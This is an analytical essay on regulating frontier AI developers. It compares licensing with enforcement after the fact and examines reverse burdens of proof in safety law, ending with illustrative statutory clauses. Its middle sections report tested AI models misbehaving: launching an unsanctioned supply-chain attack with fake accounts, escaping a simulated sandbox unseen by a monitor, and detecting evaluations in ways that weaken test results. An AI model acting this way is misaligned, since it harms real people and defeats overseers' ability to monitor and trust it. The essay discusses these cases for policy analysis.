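Whether a review is worth the delay also depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a review delays a release by four weeks and costs £4 million. If it finds that the developer has left out a £20 million filter that would avert £30 million of expected harm, adding the filter brings a net benefit of £10 million. The review is therefore worth its cost only if there is at least a 40% chance that the filter is missing and the reviewers notice. If the attack would do £1 trillion of damage instead of £10 billion, the filter would avert £3 billion of expected harm, and a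 chance of about 1 in 750 would be enough.

Frequent updates make permission harder to administer. A year is a reasonable time to license a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer may release several models in that time. A regulator could approve a range of future changes in advance. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, the developer allows for some additional training and a year of expected improvements in how people use the model. The developer needs a new case only when it exceeds those margins. Offshore operators likewise need fresh acceptance only for major changes. Someone must still check that a change the developer calls minor is minor, which is also a weakness of ControlAI's automatic approvals.

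The regulator would also need enough experts, or it might approve whatever it received or delay everything. Britain has licensed nuclear power since the 1960s, yet the government acknowledged in its response to the taskforce that nuclear regulators' pay has not kept pace with the skill their specialists need. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) accepts that AI companies are better placed than regulators to evaluate their own models, and proposes compulsory reports and accredited outside auditors to narrow the gap. The regulator would at least have few applicants, which is one of Buhl and colleagues' conditions for using safety cases.

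*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. This approach is compatible with either requiring permission first or enforcing afterwards, because inspectors inside a company could follow its work closely without having the power to approve each model.

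Both systems would be weaker against foreign developers. A British regulator could not stop a training run in California, and a British court might struggle to punish the company responsible. But if developers needed permission first, the regulator could refuse them access to the British market without taking them to court. ControlAI's application licence would give foreign developers a reason to cooperate if British businesses could build only on licensed models. Neither system would protect Britain from a model that escaped from a foreign laboratory.

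The clearest weakness of requiring permission only for release is that it doesn't cover internal use. A model could escape, or an employee could misuse it, before the public had access. Of the company-backed plans for blocking powers, Amodei's covers internal training but Anthropic's October draft does not. ControlAI's training licence applies early enough, but the regulator can then examine only the developer's plans, because there is no model to test. Nuclear regulators handle a similar problem by approving the organisation first and the riskier steps later. An AI regulator could likewise license the developer, then require its permission before a trained model went into internal use and again before release. Ayobami suggests notification before training and checkpoints during it for the most dangerous models.

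### The case for enforcement afterwards

Supporters of enforcement afterwards can argue that it keeps responsibility with the developer. A company that needs approval has a reason to write whatever the regulator wants to read, as the taskforce found in nuclear power. If it may instead have to justify itself to a jury, it has a reason to find the dangers the regulator would miss. After a fatal accident, it would have to show under section 40 and *Chargot* that it could not reasonably have done more, including in ways no inspector had suggested. Approval could weaken that incentive because the developer, though still liable, could tell the jury that the government's own experts had thought its precautions adequate.

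Enforcement afterwards also makes better use of scarce experts. The experts could concentrate on the most worrying models instead of routine applications, and could stop a dangerous model with a prohibition notice. Developers would not lose weeks waiting for a decision, and the regulator would have to justify its demands instead of relying on developers to accept them to avoid delay.

The case for enforcement afterwards is persuasive for harms that a notice can stop or a court can repair, which probably includes most everyday misuse. It depends on the regulator learning about a danger early, so developers would at least have to report their training plans, test results and internal incidents. The case is much weaker for a model that could escape or help to cause mass deaths within hours of its first use. Inspectors with the power to act visited the Piper Alpha platform a month before it was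 destroyed and did not see the danger.

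## Do the reasons for reversing the burden hold for AI developers?

In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal gave five reasons for making an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Some apply better than others to frontier AI developers. Developers chose to enter their business, and they know much more than a prosecutor about which precautions they took and rejected. But they often do not know how their models will behave, so a developer that hides nothing may still be unable to prove its defence.

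### Choosing a regulated business

The judges reasoned that people who enter a regulated line of work, probably for gain, accept the controls that come with it. Frontier developers chose their work, and most are private companies, though Buhl and colleagues note that a non-profit or a government could train a frontier system too.

It is less clear that the work is regulated. Britain has no special rules for training frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is not trying to impose any. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to develop best practice with the industry, which might later inform formal standards. If Parliament created a duty, anyone who went on training models would have accepted it. But the same would be true of any activity a legislature regulated, so this reason cannot justify much by itself. This reason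 also would not cover a model whose weights the developer had published before the law changed and could no longer recall.

Jamas Hodivala, the company's lawyer in the care-home case, raised a narrower objection. He accepted that it can be fair to make someone in a regulated business prove that they did not know a relevant fact, but said it does not follow that they should have to prove "an objective state of affairs", such as whether a precaution was practicable (Lord Justice Bean, 2021, *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v*). The court did not answer this point. The distinction matters for AI because a developer can give evidence about what it knew much more easily than about what its model would have done.

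### Proving a risk before anyone is hurt

Under section 3, the prosecutor must first prove that the accused exposed someone to a material risk. This protects the accused and makes the reverse burden easier to defend. Hodivala cited Lord Woolf, who said in an earlier case that a court is more likely to accept a reverse burden if the prosecutor still has to prove the essential ingredients of the offence.

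An incident in July 2026 shows what exposure without injury might look like. AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

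A prosecutor could point to an identifiable danger here, but would have trouble deciding whom to charge. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models. Anthropic could argue that the testers had created the exposure. Section 3 also might not apply, because it protects only health and safety and the danger was mainly to software.

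Experts also disagree about how dangerous frontier models are. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technical change. Some disagreement can remain even when outside experts see a developer's private data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That section concerns models that help to build their successors. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

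A disagreement like that need not defeat a prosecution. "Material" means only more than trivial or fanciful, and a low chance of a very large disaster could qualify. The jury would have to be sure that the risk was real, but not that it was large. Prosecution would be much harder if credible experts disagreed about whether a danger was real at all. Dangers that a model has shown in tests would therefore be the easiest to prosecute. The hardest would be those that nobody has observed, such as a model deceiving its developer for months, and these include some of the most serious dangers.

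A legislature could avoid the problem by treating every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power as a material risk. The prosecutor would then have to prove little more than the size of the training run, and the reverse burden would lose one of its main justifications.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

In *Davies*, the judges asked whether the defence concerned something the accused was likely to know or could readily find out. AI developers already know, or can readily find out, much of the relevant evidence. They have the training records, the test results and the staff who can explain them. They also know which safeguards they rejected, why they rejected them and what each would have cost.

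METR's work at Anthropic shows how far outsiders depend on the company. In late 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the access covered training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR called this access unprecedented. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

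Companies do not always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report was about misaligned AI agents, and the pace of research is more commercially sensitive.

The public can also get a simpler account than evaluators do. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 but described a figure above 2 as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Developers can also decide who tests their models. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access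 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

This secrecy is at least as strong a reason for compulsory disclosure as for reversing the burden. METR and AISI had to rely on Anthropic's consent, but a prosecutor or regulator could have legal powers to demand documents. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Australia's advisers cited inspectors' powers as one reason for leaving the burden on the prosecutor.

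Disclosure would close only part of the gap. An investigator who has never heard of an experimental safeguard will not know to ask why the developer dropped it, and may need the developer's staff to explain the documents. A developer that had to prove its defence would have a reason to give the explanation itself.

### What developers do not know either

Developers can have the data without understanding it. Much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

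Model behaviour is a harder problem. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. They also found that many of the properties that let people monitor a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on pre-release tests of models.

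凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the figures. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In another test, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. With the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

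The 96% figure matters because developers use tests to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs. If those runs are a fair sample of real use, then by a standard rule of thumb the true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and those runs are no guide to how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Only 40 informative runs remain, and the limit rises to 3 in 40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times higher.

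That is the worst case, because a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and still behave normally. But nobody has a good estimate of how much to discount the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those of Opus 5, reviewers linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema criticizes Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

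AISI has had the same difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models to work as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. In later tests, two newer Anthropic models did not sabotage the research spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

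Bad behaviour in tests is more informative than good behaviour. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Bad test results would therefore count against a developer at nearly full weight, more than good results would count in its favour.

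### Can an honest developer prove its defence?

Under section 40, the developer would have to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, not that its model was safe. It can show which precautions it took, which it omitted and what each omitted one would have cost, but it may be unable to show how much harm the omitted ones would have prevented.

Suppose the safeguard is human review of everything a model does inside the company, which would cost £20 million. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer may refuse if the review would avert less than about £6.7 million of expected harm. If the developer's tests reliably predict the model's behaviour, it may be able to prove that the review would avert only £2 million. If the model might have behaved well only because the situation looked like a test, the true figure could be £30 million. A jury that could not decide whether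 the figure was more likely to be above or below £6.7 million would have to convict, even if the developer had disclosed everything it knew.

The knowledge reason in *Davies* does not justify that result, because here the accused does not know the answer and cannot readily find it out. A different argument for it is that the developer created the uncertainty and is best placed to reduce it, by designing better tests, watching the model in limited use or postponing the release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several methods, including simulated deployment and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses where each falls short. A developer that tried hard to measure how suspicion of a test changed its model's behaviour, and failed, deserves more sympathy than one that never tried. The second would be in the position of the Coal Board in *Edwards*,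 which had never considered whether it could support the road.

### What should the trial be about?

The judges in *Davies* wanted the trial to examine the accused's conduct rather than the enforcing authority's opinions, partly because the accused might be the only real expert. Hodivala replied that prosecutors always set out the missing precautions anyway and that both sides call experts, so reversing the burden does not change what the trial examines.

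His reply is weaker for frontier AI than for baths. Any competent engineer can say what kind of valve a nursing home needs for its baths. For an unreleased model, the best experts may work for the accused developer, and independent experts may never have seen the model. METR and AISI could supply witnesses, so the developer would not be the only source of expertise, but the quality of their evidence would depend on how much access they had been given.

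However, a reverse burden might force a developer to reveal its training methods, or the details of a dangerous capability, to prove that it had done enough. An employer can usually explain the safety of its ladders and valves in open court without disclosing anything others could misuse. Courts would need a way to hear a developer's evidence in private. Otherwise, the developer might have to choose between being convicted and disclosing information that would make the world less safe.

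### Are the penalties mild enough?

Mild penalties help to justify a reverse burden but are not essential, since the burden in section 40 survived the introduction of prison sentences.

For AI, this reason is strongest when only the company is on trial. A legislature would need much larger fines than usual to influence the richest developers, but a mistaken fine would take money from shareholders without sending anyone to prison. The reason is weakest for directors, who could be imprisoned. Australia's advisers left the burden on the prosecutor partly because they wanted heavier penalties.

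### Which mistake costs more?

Another argument for reversing the burden is based on the harm that different mistakes would do. A regulator or court can wrongly stop a safe model or wrongly permit a dangerous one. If the second mistake is much worse, it seems sensible to accept more of the first.

Let p be the chance that releasing a model would cause a catastrophe, H the harm, and L the loss from refusing a model that would have caused none. Permission has an expected cost of p × H, and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

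p > L / (L + H).

If L is £1 billion and H is £10 billion, the regulator should refuse once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 9%. If H is £1 trillion, it should refuse at about 0.1%. A regulator that had to prove the model would probably cause a catastrophe could not refuse until the chance passed 50%.

Reversing the burden would not fix this by itself. A developer that had to prove only that its model would probably not cause a catastrophe could succeed even if the chance of one were 49%. The argument therefore supports changing what must be proved as well as who must prove it. For example, the law could require the developer to prove that the chance is below 0.1%. The burden of proof would then determine the outcome when the evidence is too poor to show whether the model meets that limit.

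The calculation also depends on what rivals do. If a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model, refusing this one might avert only a tenth of the expected harm. With H at £1 trillion, the probability of harm at which refusal becomes worthwhile would then rise from 0.1% to about 1%. On the other hand, a regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal when better evidence arrives, which isn't possible with a catastrophe.

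The argument is much stronger for licences than for prosecutions. Refusing a licence keeps a dangerous model off the market. A verdict usually comes after the decision to release the model, so a wrongful acquittal doesn't directly allow a catastrophe, although frequent acquittals might make other developers less careful. A wrongful conviction punishes someone who had done enough to reduce the risk. Hodivala told the court, "Allowing the innocent to go free does not undermine the regulatory regime".

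### An impossible proof

Developers can object that nobody could meet the burden. Buhl and colleagues, who support safety cases, say that researchers do not yet know how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

The usual reply is that the law would require a probability, not a guarantee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already argues in those terms. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model with harmful aims across many situations) is "very unlikely", and lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or notice tests more often, than the company believes. A court could weigh an argument like that on the balance of probabilities.

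The reply is convincing about the overall level of risk, but less so about the question in section 40, which is whether one more safeguard was worth its cost. If developers cannot answer that question for some class of model, a licensing body can withhold a licence until they can. A criminal court might instead ease the burden of proof. In *Sheldrake*, the House of Lords reduced the burden for the terrorism defence to an evidential one, partly because the accused would find the defence so hard to prove, and a developer could ask for the same treatment.

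### An advantage for large firms

A reverse burden would suit companies that can afford large safety teams, outside evaluators and years of record-keeping. A smaller developer might have an equally safe model but be less able to prove it.

A less dangerous model needs fewer precautions and a shorter explanation. Recognised good practice would help small developers more, because they could then show that they had followed an accepted standard, as British employers usually do. AISI's work on best practice could eventually provide such standards. But the largest developers have the most experience to contribute, so the standards may end up describing what those companies already do, which only they can easily afford.

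### Defensive paperwork

The remaining objection is that developers would write documents to protect themselves in court rather than to find dangers, as the Nimrod Review found with an aircraft's safety case. A long safety argument can also be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk.

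But METR could find the weakness because Anthropic had written down its reasoning and let an outside critic read it. A developer that expects prosecutors' experts to read its documents has a reason to fix such faults beforehand.

Examining a developer's documents will not reveal the tests it chose not to run. A company worried about its legal defence could choose tests it expected to pass, and a jury would notice the missing ones only if a witness pointed them out. Independent evaluators who choose their own tests would be the best protection, but they would need a legal right of access, since developers can at present exclude them.

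## What would have to be decided in drafting such a duty?

A legislature would have to make about ten choices to draft a usable version of this duty. Existing statutes contain wording it could adopt for most of them, and small differences in wording can change who wins a case.

### Who owes the duty, and for which models?

The simplest way to draft the duty would be to copy section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which applies to "every employer". It covers a self-employed person only if regulations list their kind of business. Australia's model law applies more widely, to any "person conducting a business or undertaking". Under Queensland's version, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, the business need not be for profit, so a non-profit laboratory would owe the duty. A group of volunteers with no employees would not owe it, so an online collective that trained a model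 together might be exempt.

California's SB 53 is narrower, because its stricter rules depend on the developer's revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, the revenue of affiliates counts towards the $500 million threshold, so a rich company cannot avoid these rules by training its models through a small subsidiary. But a new company with billions in investment and no sales would not be covered by them. An earlier version set the threshold at $100 million, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that lawmakers raised it to address opposition.

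Often several companies could prevent the same harm. Section 16 of Queensland's Act lets more than one person owe the same duty, each to the extent that it can "influence and control the matter". Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would be responsible for the model's misuse filter, and a business that built a product on the model would be responsible for who could use that product. Neither could avoid its duty by signing away its control in a contract.

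Queensland's separate duty on designers would be a poor template for AI. It protects people who use a product "for a purpose for which it was designed", so it would not cover attacks on power grids, which no developer designs a model to carry out.

A British law could cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose models might do Britain "substantial and foreseeable" harm. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggest such a clause in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, written after a meeting of experts. They propose that Britain rely on foreign regulators' assurances where it can, and keep the power to act directly in an emergency.

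Drafters would also have to decide which models the duty covers. SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer can predict that number before training starts. A test based on capabilities would cover small but dangerous models, but the developer might not know until after training that the duty had applied. Computing thresholds, however, go out of date. California's lawmakers dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust who counts as a developer, and instead asked a state department to recommend changes every year.

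The duty could start at three different points:

- **Release.** SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but not if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A duty that used this definition would not have applied when AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026.
- **Internal use.** This covers a model that escapes, or that an employee misuses, before release. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months.
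- **Training.** Section 3 of the British Act covers the way an employer conducts its whole "undertaking". A similar duty would make a developer consider removing dangerous training data while that is still cheap.

### Whose safety, and how much of it?

Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act protect the health and safety of employees and the public, but they leave out economic loss, which makes up most of the damage in the grid attack. SB 53 covers property as well as people, but only for catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident, so a hundred unconnected killings would not qualify. It refers to "damage to, or loss of, property", and lawyers could argue about whether that includes business lost during a blackout. A drafter who wants the duty to cover lost business should mention economic loss explicitly.

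The qualifier then determines how much the developer must do:

- **No qualifier.** HSE explains that "shall" on its own creates an absolute duty, and that a defendant cannot argue that compliance was impossible.
- **"So far as is practicable".** The developer must do whatever current knowledge allows, regardless of cost. It would have to install the £20 million filter even to avert £2 million of expected harm.
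- **"So far as is reasonably practicable".** The developer may leave out the filter if its cost is grossly disproportionate. Section 18 of the Australian model law puts "grossly disproportionate" in the text, which would avoid the British dispute over whether the disproportion must be gross. A drafter could go further and specify a factor, such as 3.
- **"Reasonable care".** This was SB 1047's final wording. An American court would probably apply something close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

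A duty qualified by "reasonably practicable" or "reasonable care" could still let a developer run a very large risk if reducing it would be too expensive. To prevent that, the law needs a tolerability ceiling, a level of risk that developers may not exceed whatever the expense of reducing it. The general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* contain no wording for one. A number in the statute would be clear but hard to change. A phrase such as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" would last longer, but a court would have to work out what it meant. The law could also let a minister set the number by regulation, as section 15 of the 1974 Act lets the Secretary of State do for many other details of safety law.

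### Who proves it, and as of what date?

A drafter can choose between three rules on proof, and each has a statutory model.

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts the legal burden on the accused, who must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". A British court could still interpret the same words in a new clause as imposing only an evidential burden. The accused would then only have to raise enough evidence to put the issue in dispute, and the prosecution would have to disprove it. HSE's guidance gives the example of *R v Keogh*, a 2007 case in which the Court of Appeal interpreted reverse burdens in the Official Secrets Act this way.

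The middle option gives the accused only an evidential burden. The Australian Government's *Employment and Workplace Relations Legislation Amendment (Application of Criminal Code) Regulations 2001* (2001) did this for employers who submitted a compulsory report late. Employers had a defence if sending the report on time was "not reasonably practicable", and a note stated that the defendant had an evidential burden.

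The third option puts the whole burden of proof on the prosecution. A drafter can do this by putting "reasonably practicable" in the duty and adding nothing like section 40, as Australia did, but stating the burden explicitly is safer. Queensland's Act does so for its offence of negligent or reckless conduct, providing that "the prosecution bears the burden of proving" that the accused had no reasonable excuse.

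A reverse burden would save the regulator less work than it might seem to. HSE advises its inspectors to present evidence of what the defendant could reasonably have done, even though section 40 does not require it, because they may have no chance to do so once the prosecution case has closed.

The date matters because evidence about models changes quickly. Suppose a developer releases a model in January without the filter, when the best estimate is that the filter would avert £2 million of expected harm. In March, new tests raise the estimate to £30 million. If the law judges the developer only as of the release date, the developer never has to install the filter. If the duty continues after release, the developer must install it once it has the new results. If courts may use hindsight, the developer has been in breach since January, although it could not have known the March results then.

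Section 18 of the Australian law avoids hindsight by limiting the duty to what "is, or was at a particular time" reasonably able to be done. It also takes into account what the person "ought reasonably to know", so a developer could not excuse its ignorance of a risk by saying it had not run the tests. A continuing duty would suit most models, but it could do little about a model once the developer had published its weights. A court would then have to focus on the decision to publish.

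### What is following an approved code worth?

An approved code of practice is official guidance on how to meet a legal duty. Under section 16 of the 1974 Act, HSE can write such a code or approve one written by somebody else, but it must first consult and obtain the Secretary of State's consent. Under section 17, failing to follow the code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecutor shows that the accused failed to follow a relevant provision, the court must take the matter covered by that provision "as proved", unless it is satisfied that the accused met the duty in some other way.

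A provision like section 17 can shift the burden even without section 40. Under an Australian-style AI duty, the prosecutor would normally have to prove that a misuse filter was reasonably practicable. But if the duty came with a provision like section 17, and an approved code called for the filter, the prosecutor would only have to prove that the developer had not installed one. The developer would then have to show that it had met its duty without the filter.

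It is not entirely clear what the developer would have to show. HSE describes the alternative to following the code as adopting "suitable alternative measures". On that view, a developer that left out the filter because it cost too much, and put nothing in its place, would have no defence. But the section refers only to complying "otherwise" than by following the code, so a developer could argue that it complied because the duty never required such an expensive filter. An AI bill should specify whether a developer can rely on that argument.

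Australian states give their codes different effects:

| Place | If the business follows the code | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No guarantee that it has complied | Court takes the point as proved unless the business complied another way |
| Tasmania | Evidence that it complied | Evidence that it did not |
| Victoria | Law treats it as having complied | No presumption against it |
| New South Wales and Queensland | Meets the duty to follow codes | Breach, unless its own method is at least as safe |

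Tasmania's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012* (AustLII, 2012) lets a court rely on a code of practice to determine what is reasonably practicable, but does not shift the burden of proof. Victoria's *Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004* (AustLII, 2004) creates a safe harbour, so complying with a code counts as complying with the duty. Businesses would like that certainty, but it would be risky for AI, because a developer could rely on an old code even after finding a better and cheaper filter.

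New South Wales made its codes of practice compulsory on 1 July 2026. SafeWork NSW's *Codes of practice* describes them as minimum standards. A business that breaks one can face a penalty on top of any for breaching the general duty, according to Holding Redlich's *Codes of practice now mandatory in New South Wales* (2026).

Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to start with broad principles and become more specific as regulators learn. Codes would help with this, because a regulator can revise a code without asking Parliament to amend the Act. But the stronger a code's legal effect, the more it matters who wrote it. If large developers drafted the code, they would also be drafting the presumption that a court later applied to their smaller competitors.

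### Criminal or civil, and are directors liable?

SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). Civil cases have a lower standard of proof than criminal ones, so the enforcer has less need for a reverse burden. But a developer that could save £20 million by leaving out a promised filter might choose to pay the penalty. Raising the penalty could create a problem in Europe, where human rights law can treat a severe enough penalty as criminal even if the statute calls it civil.

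Queensland grades its criminal offences. A company that breaches its duty faces a fine of up to 5,000 penalty units (fixed sums that the state uses to calculate fines). The maximum is 15,000 if the breach exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury, and 30,000 if the company was also negligent or reckless. Of these three offences, only the last carries a prison sentence for individuals, of up to five years. Industrial manslaughter is a separate offence. An AI law could use similar grades to answer one objection to section 40, by reversing the burden of proof for the lesser offences and making the prosecutor prove everything when someone might go to prison.

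The British model for directors' liability is section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires "consent or connivance" or "neglect". HSE's *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer* explains that consent and connivance imply that the director knew what was happening and made a decision about it. Neglect does not require knowledge. In *R v P Ltd*, a 2007 case reported in a New Law Journal digest, the question was whether the circumstances should have prompted the director to ask. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* adds that directors cannot avoid liability by organising the business so that nobody tells them about problems.

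Queensland instead gives each officer a personal duty of due diligence. Officers must take reasonable steps to understand the hazards, provide the resources to control them and check that staff use those resources. A court can convict an officer even if the company has not been convicted. The advantage for AI is that the trial is about what the director did, whereas under section 37 a director's guilt can depend partly on the company's failure to prove its own defence.

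### Three illustrative clauses

The following clauses are the author's illustrations and do not come from any statute or bill. They cover economic loss, so that all the damage from the grid attack counts.

Clause one is a British-style duty with a reverse burden:

> (1) A frontier AI developer must conduct its undertaking so as to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its frontier models do not expose anyone to a risk of death, injury or serious economic loss.
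>
> (2) A developer that fails to do so commits an offence.
>
> (3) It is for the accused to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

Clause two is an Australian-style duty that the prosecution must prove:

> (1) A frontier AI developer must take every reasonably practicable safeguard against death, injury or serious economic loss arising from its frontier models.
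>
> (2) A safeguard is reasonably practicable unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, judged on what the developer knew or ought reasonably to have known at the time.
>
> (3) A developer commits an offence if the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that a safeguard named in the charge was reasonably practicable and that the developer did not take it.

Clause three is a licence condition that the applicant must satisfy:

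> (1) A frontier AI developer must not train a frontier model, use it internally or release it without a licence for that stage.
>
> (2) The regulator must refuse the licence unless the applicant satisfies it, on the balance of probabilities, that the risk of catastrophe is below the limit set by regulations and that no further safeguard is reasonably practicable.

In the misuse-filter example, the court thought it 60% likely that the filter was reasonably practicable. Suppose the regulator reaches the same view on the same evidence, the filter is the only safeguard in dispute, and the prosecutor has proved that the model exposed people to a material risk. Any approved code has the same effect as under section 17.

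| State of the evidence | Clause one | Clause two | Clause three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely that the filter was reasonably practicable | Conviction | Acquittal | No licence without the filter |
| 60% likely, and an approved code calls for the filter | Conviction | Conviction | No licence without the filter |
| 40% likely, and the total risk is clearly below the limit | Acquittal | Acquittal | Licence |
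| 40% likely, but nobody can tell whether the total risk is below the limit | Acquittal | Acquittal | No licence |

Clauses one and two set the same standard of safety, but they lead to opposite results in the first row because only clause one requires the developer to prove its case. In the second row, the code makes their results the same. In the last row, the developer fails only under clause three, because the other two have no ceiling.

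An applicant that fails under clause three can add the filter and apply again before anyone is hurt, whereas a conviction may come after the attack. If filters were not the only issue, clause one, unlike clause two, would also require the developer to justify leaving out safeguards that the prosecutor had never mentioned.

A legislature could enact clause three alongside either of the others. If it does, it should specify whether holding a licence is a defence to prosecution. A licence is not a defence in the British nuclear and offshore industries.

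### Records of rejected safeguards

All three clauses would work better if developers had to record the safeguards they considered and rejected. The nearest existing duties don't require this. Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires employers to write down their general safety policy, and Queensland requires designers to carry out any necessary tests and pass on the results.

A useful record of the misuse filter would include its £20 million cost, the range of harm it might avert, the evidence for that range, who made the decision, and what new evidence would prompt a review. The duty should also cover safeguards in an approved code, even ones the developer had not considered, because otherwise a developer could keep its file short by considering very little. The duty could exclude minor measures to limit paperwork.

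Clause one already gives a developer a reason to keep such records. Under clause two, the records might mainly help the prosecutor, so the law would need a penalty for not keeping them. For example, it could presume that a safeguard was reasonably practicable if the developer has no record of why it rejected the safeguard, similar to the presumptions in the EU's product liability rules. In a criminal case, this would bring back part of the reverse burden, so a court might examine it as closely as section 40.

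SB 53 requires developers that publish redacted documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. That could be too short for records of safety decisions, because a developer might reject a safeguard before training a model that people then use for more than five years. It would be better to start the retention period when the model's use ends.

### Secrets in court

Records like these would amount to a list of a model's weaknesses. SB 53 protects some similar material. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. It also requires the state to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a "specific need to know", and exempts those reports from California's public records law.

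Those rules cover reports, but a trial also has to be fair and, as far as possible, open. An AI law could let a judge close part of a hearing if making the evidence public would help someone cause the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. Both sides' lawyers and experts would still see the evidence, and the judge would publish a summary. Trade secrets should have weaker protection, because disclosing them harms only the company.

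Juries make this harder, because members of the public should not have to learn how to defeat a filter to judge whether a developer should have installed it. Experts could often tell jurors how many attacks the filter stopped and what it cost, without explaining how the successful attacks worked.

Evidence from a competitor would be the hardest to handle. Suppose a prosecutor wants to show that a rival developer built a similar filter for £5 million. The accused developer must be able to challenge that figure, but the rival will not want to share its design with a competitor. The court could let independent experts, bound to secrecy, examine the design for the defence. If they could not test the claim properly without revealing the design to the accused, the prosecutor should have to either disclose it or do without the evidence.
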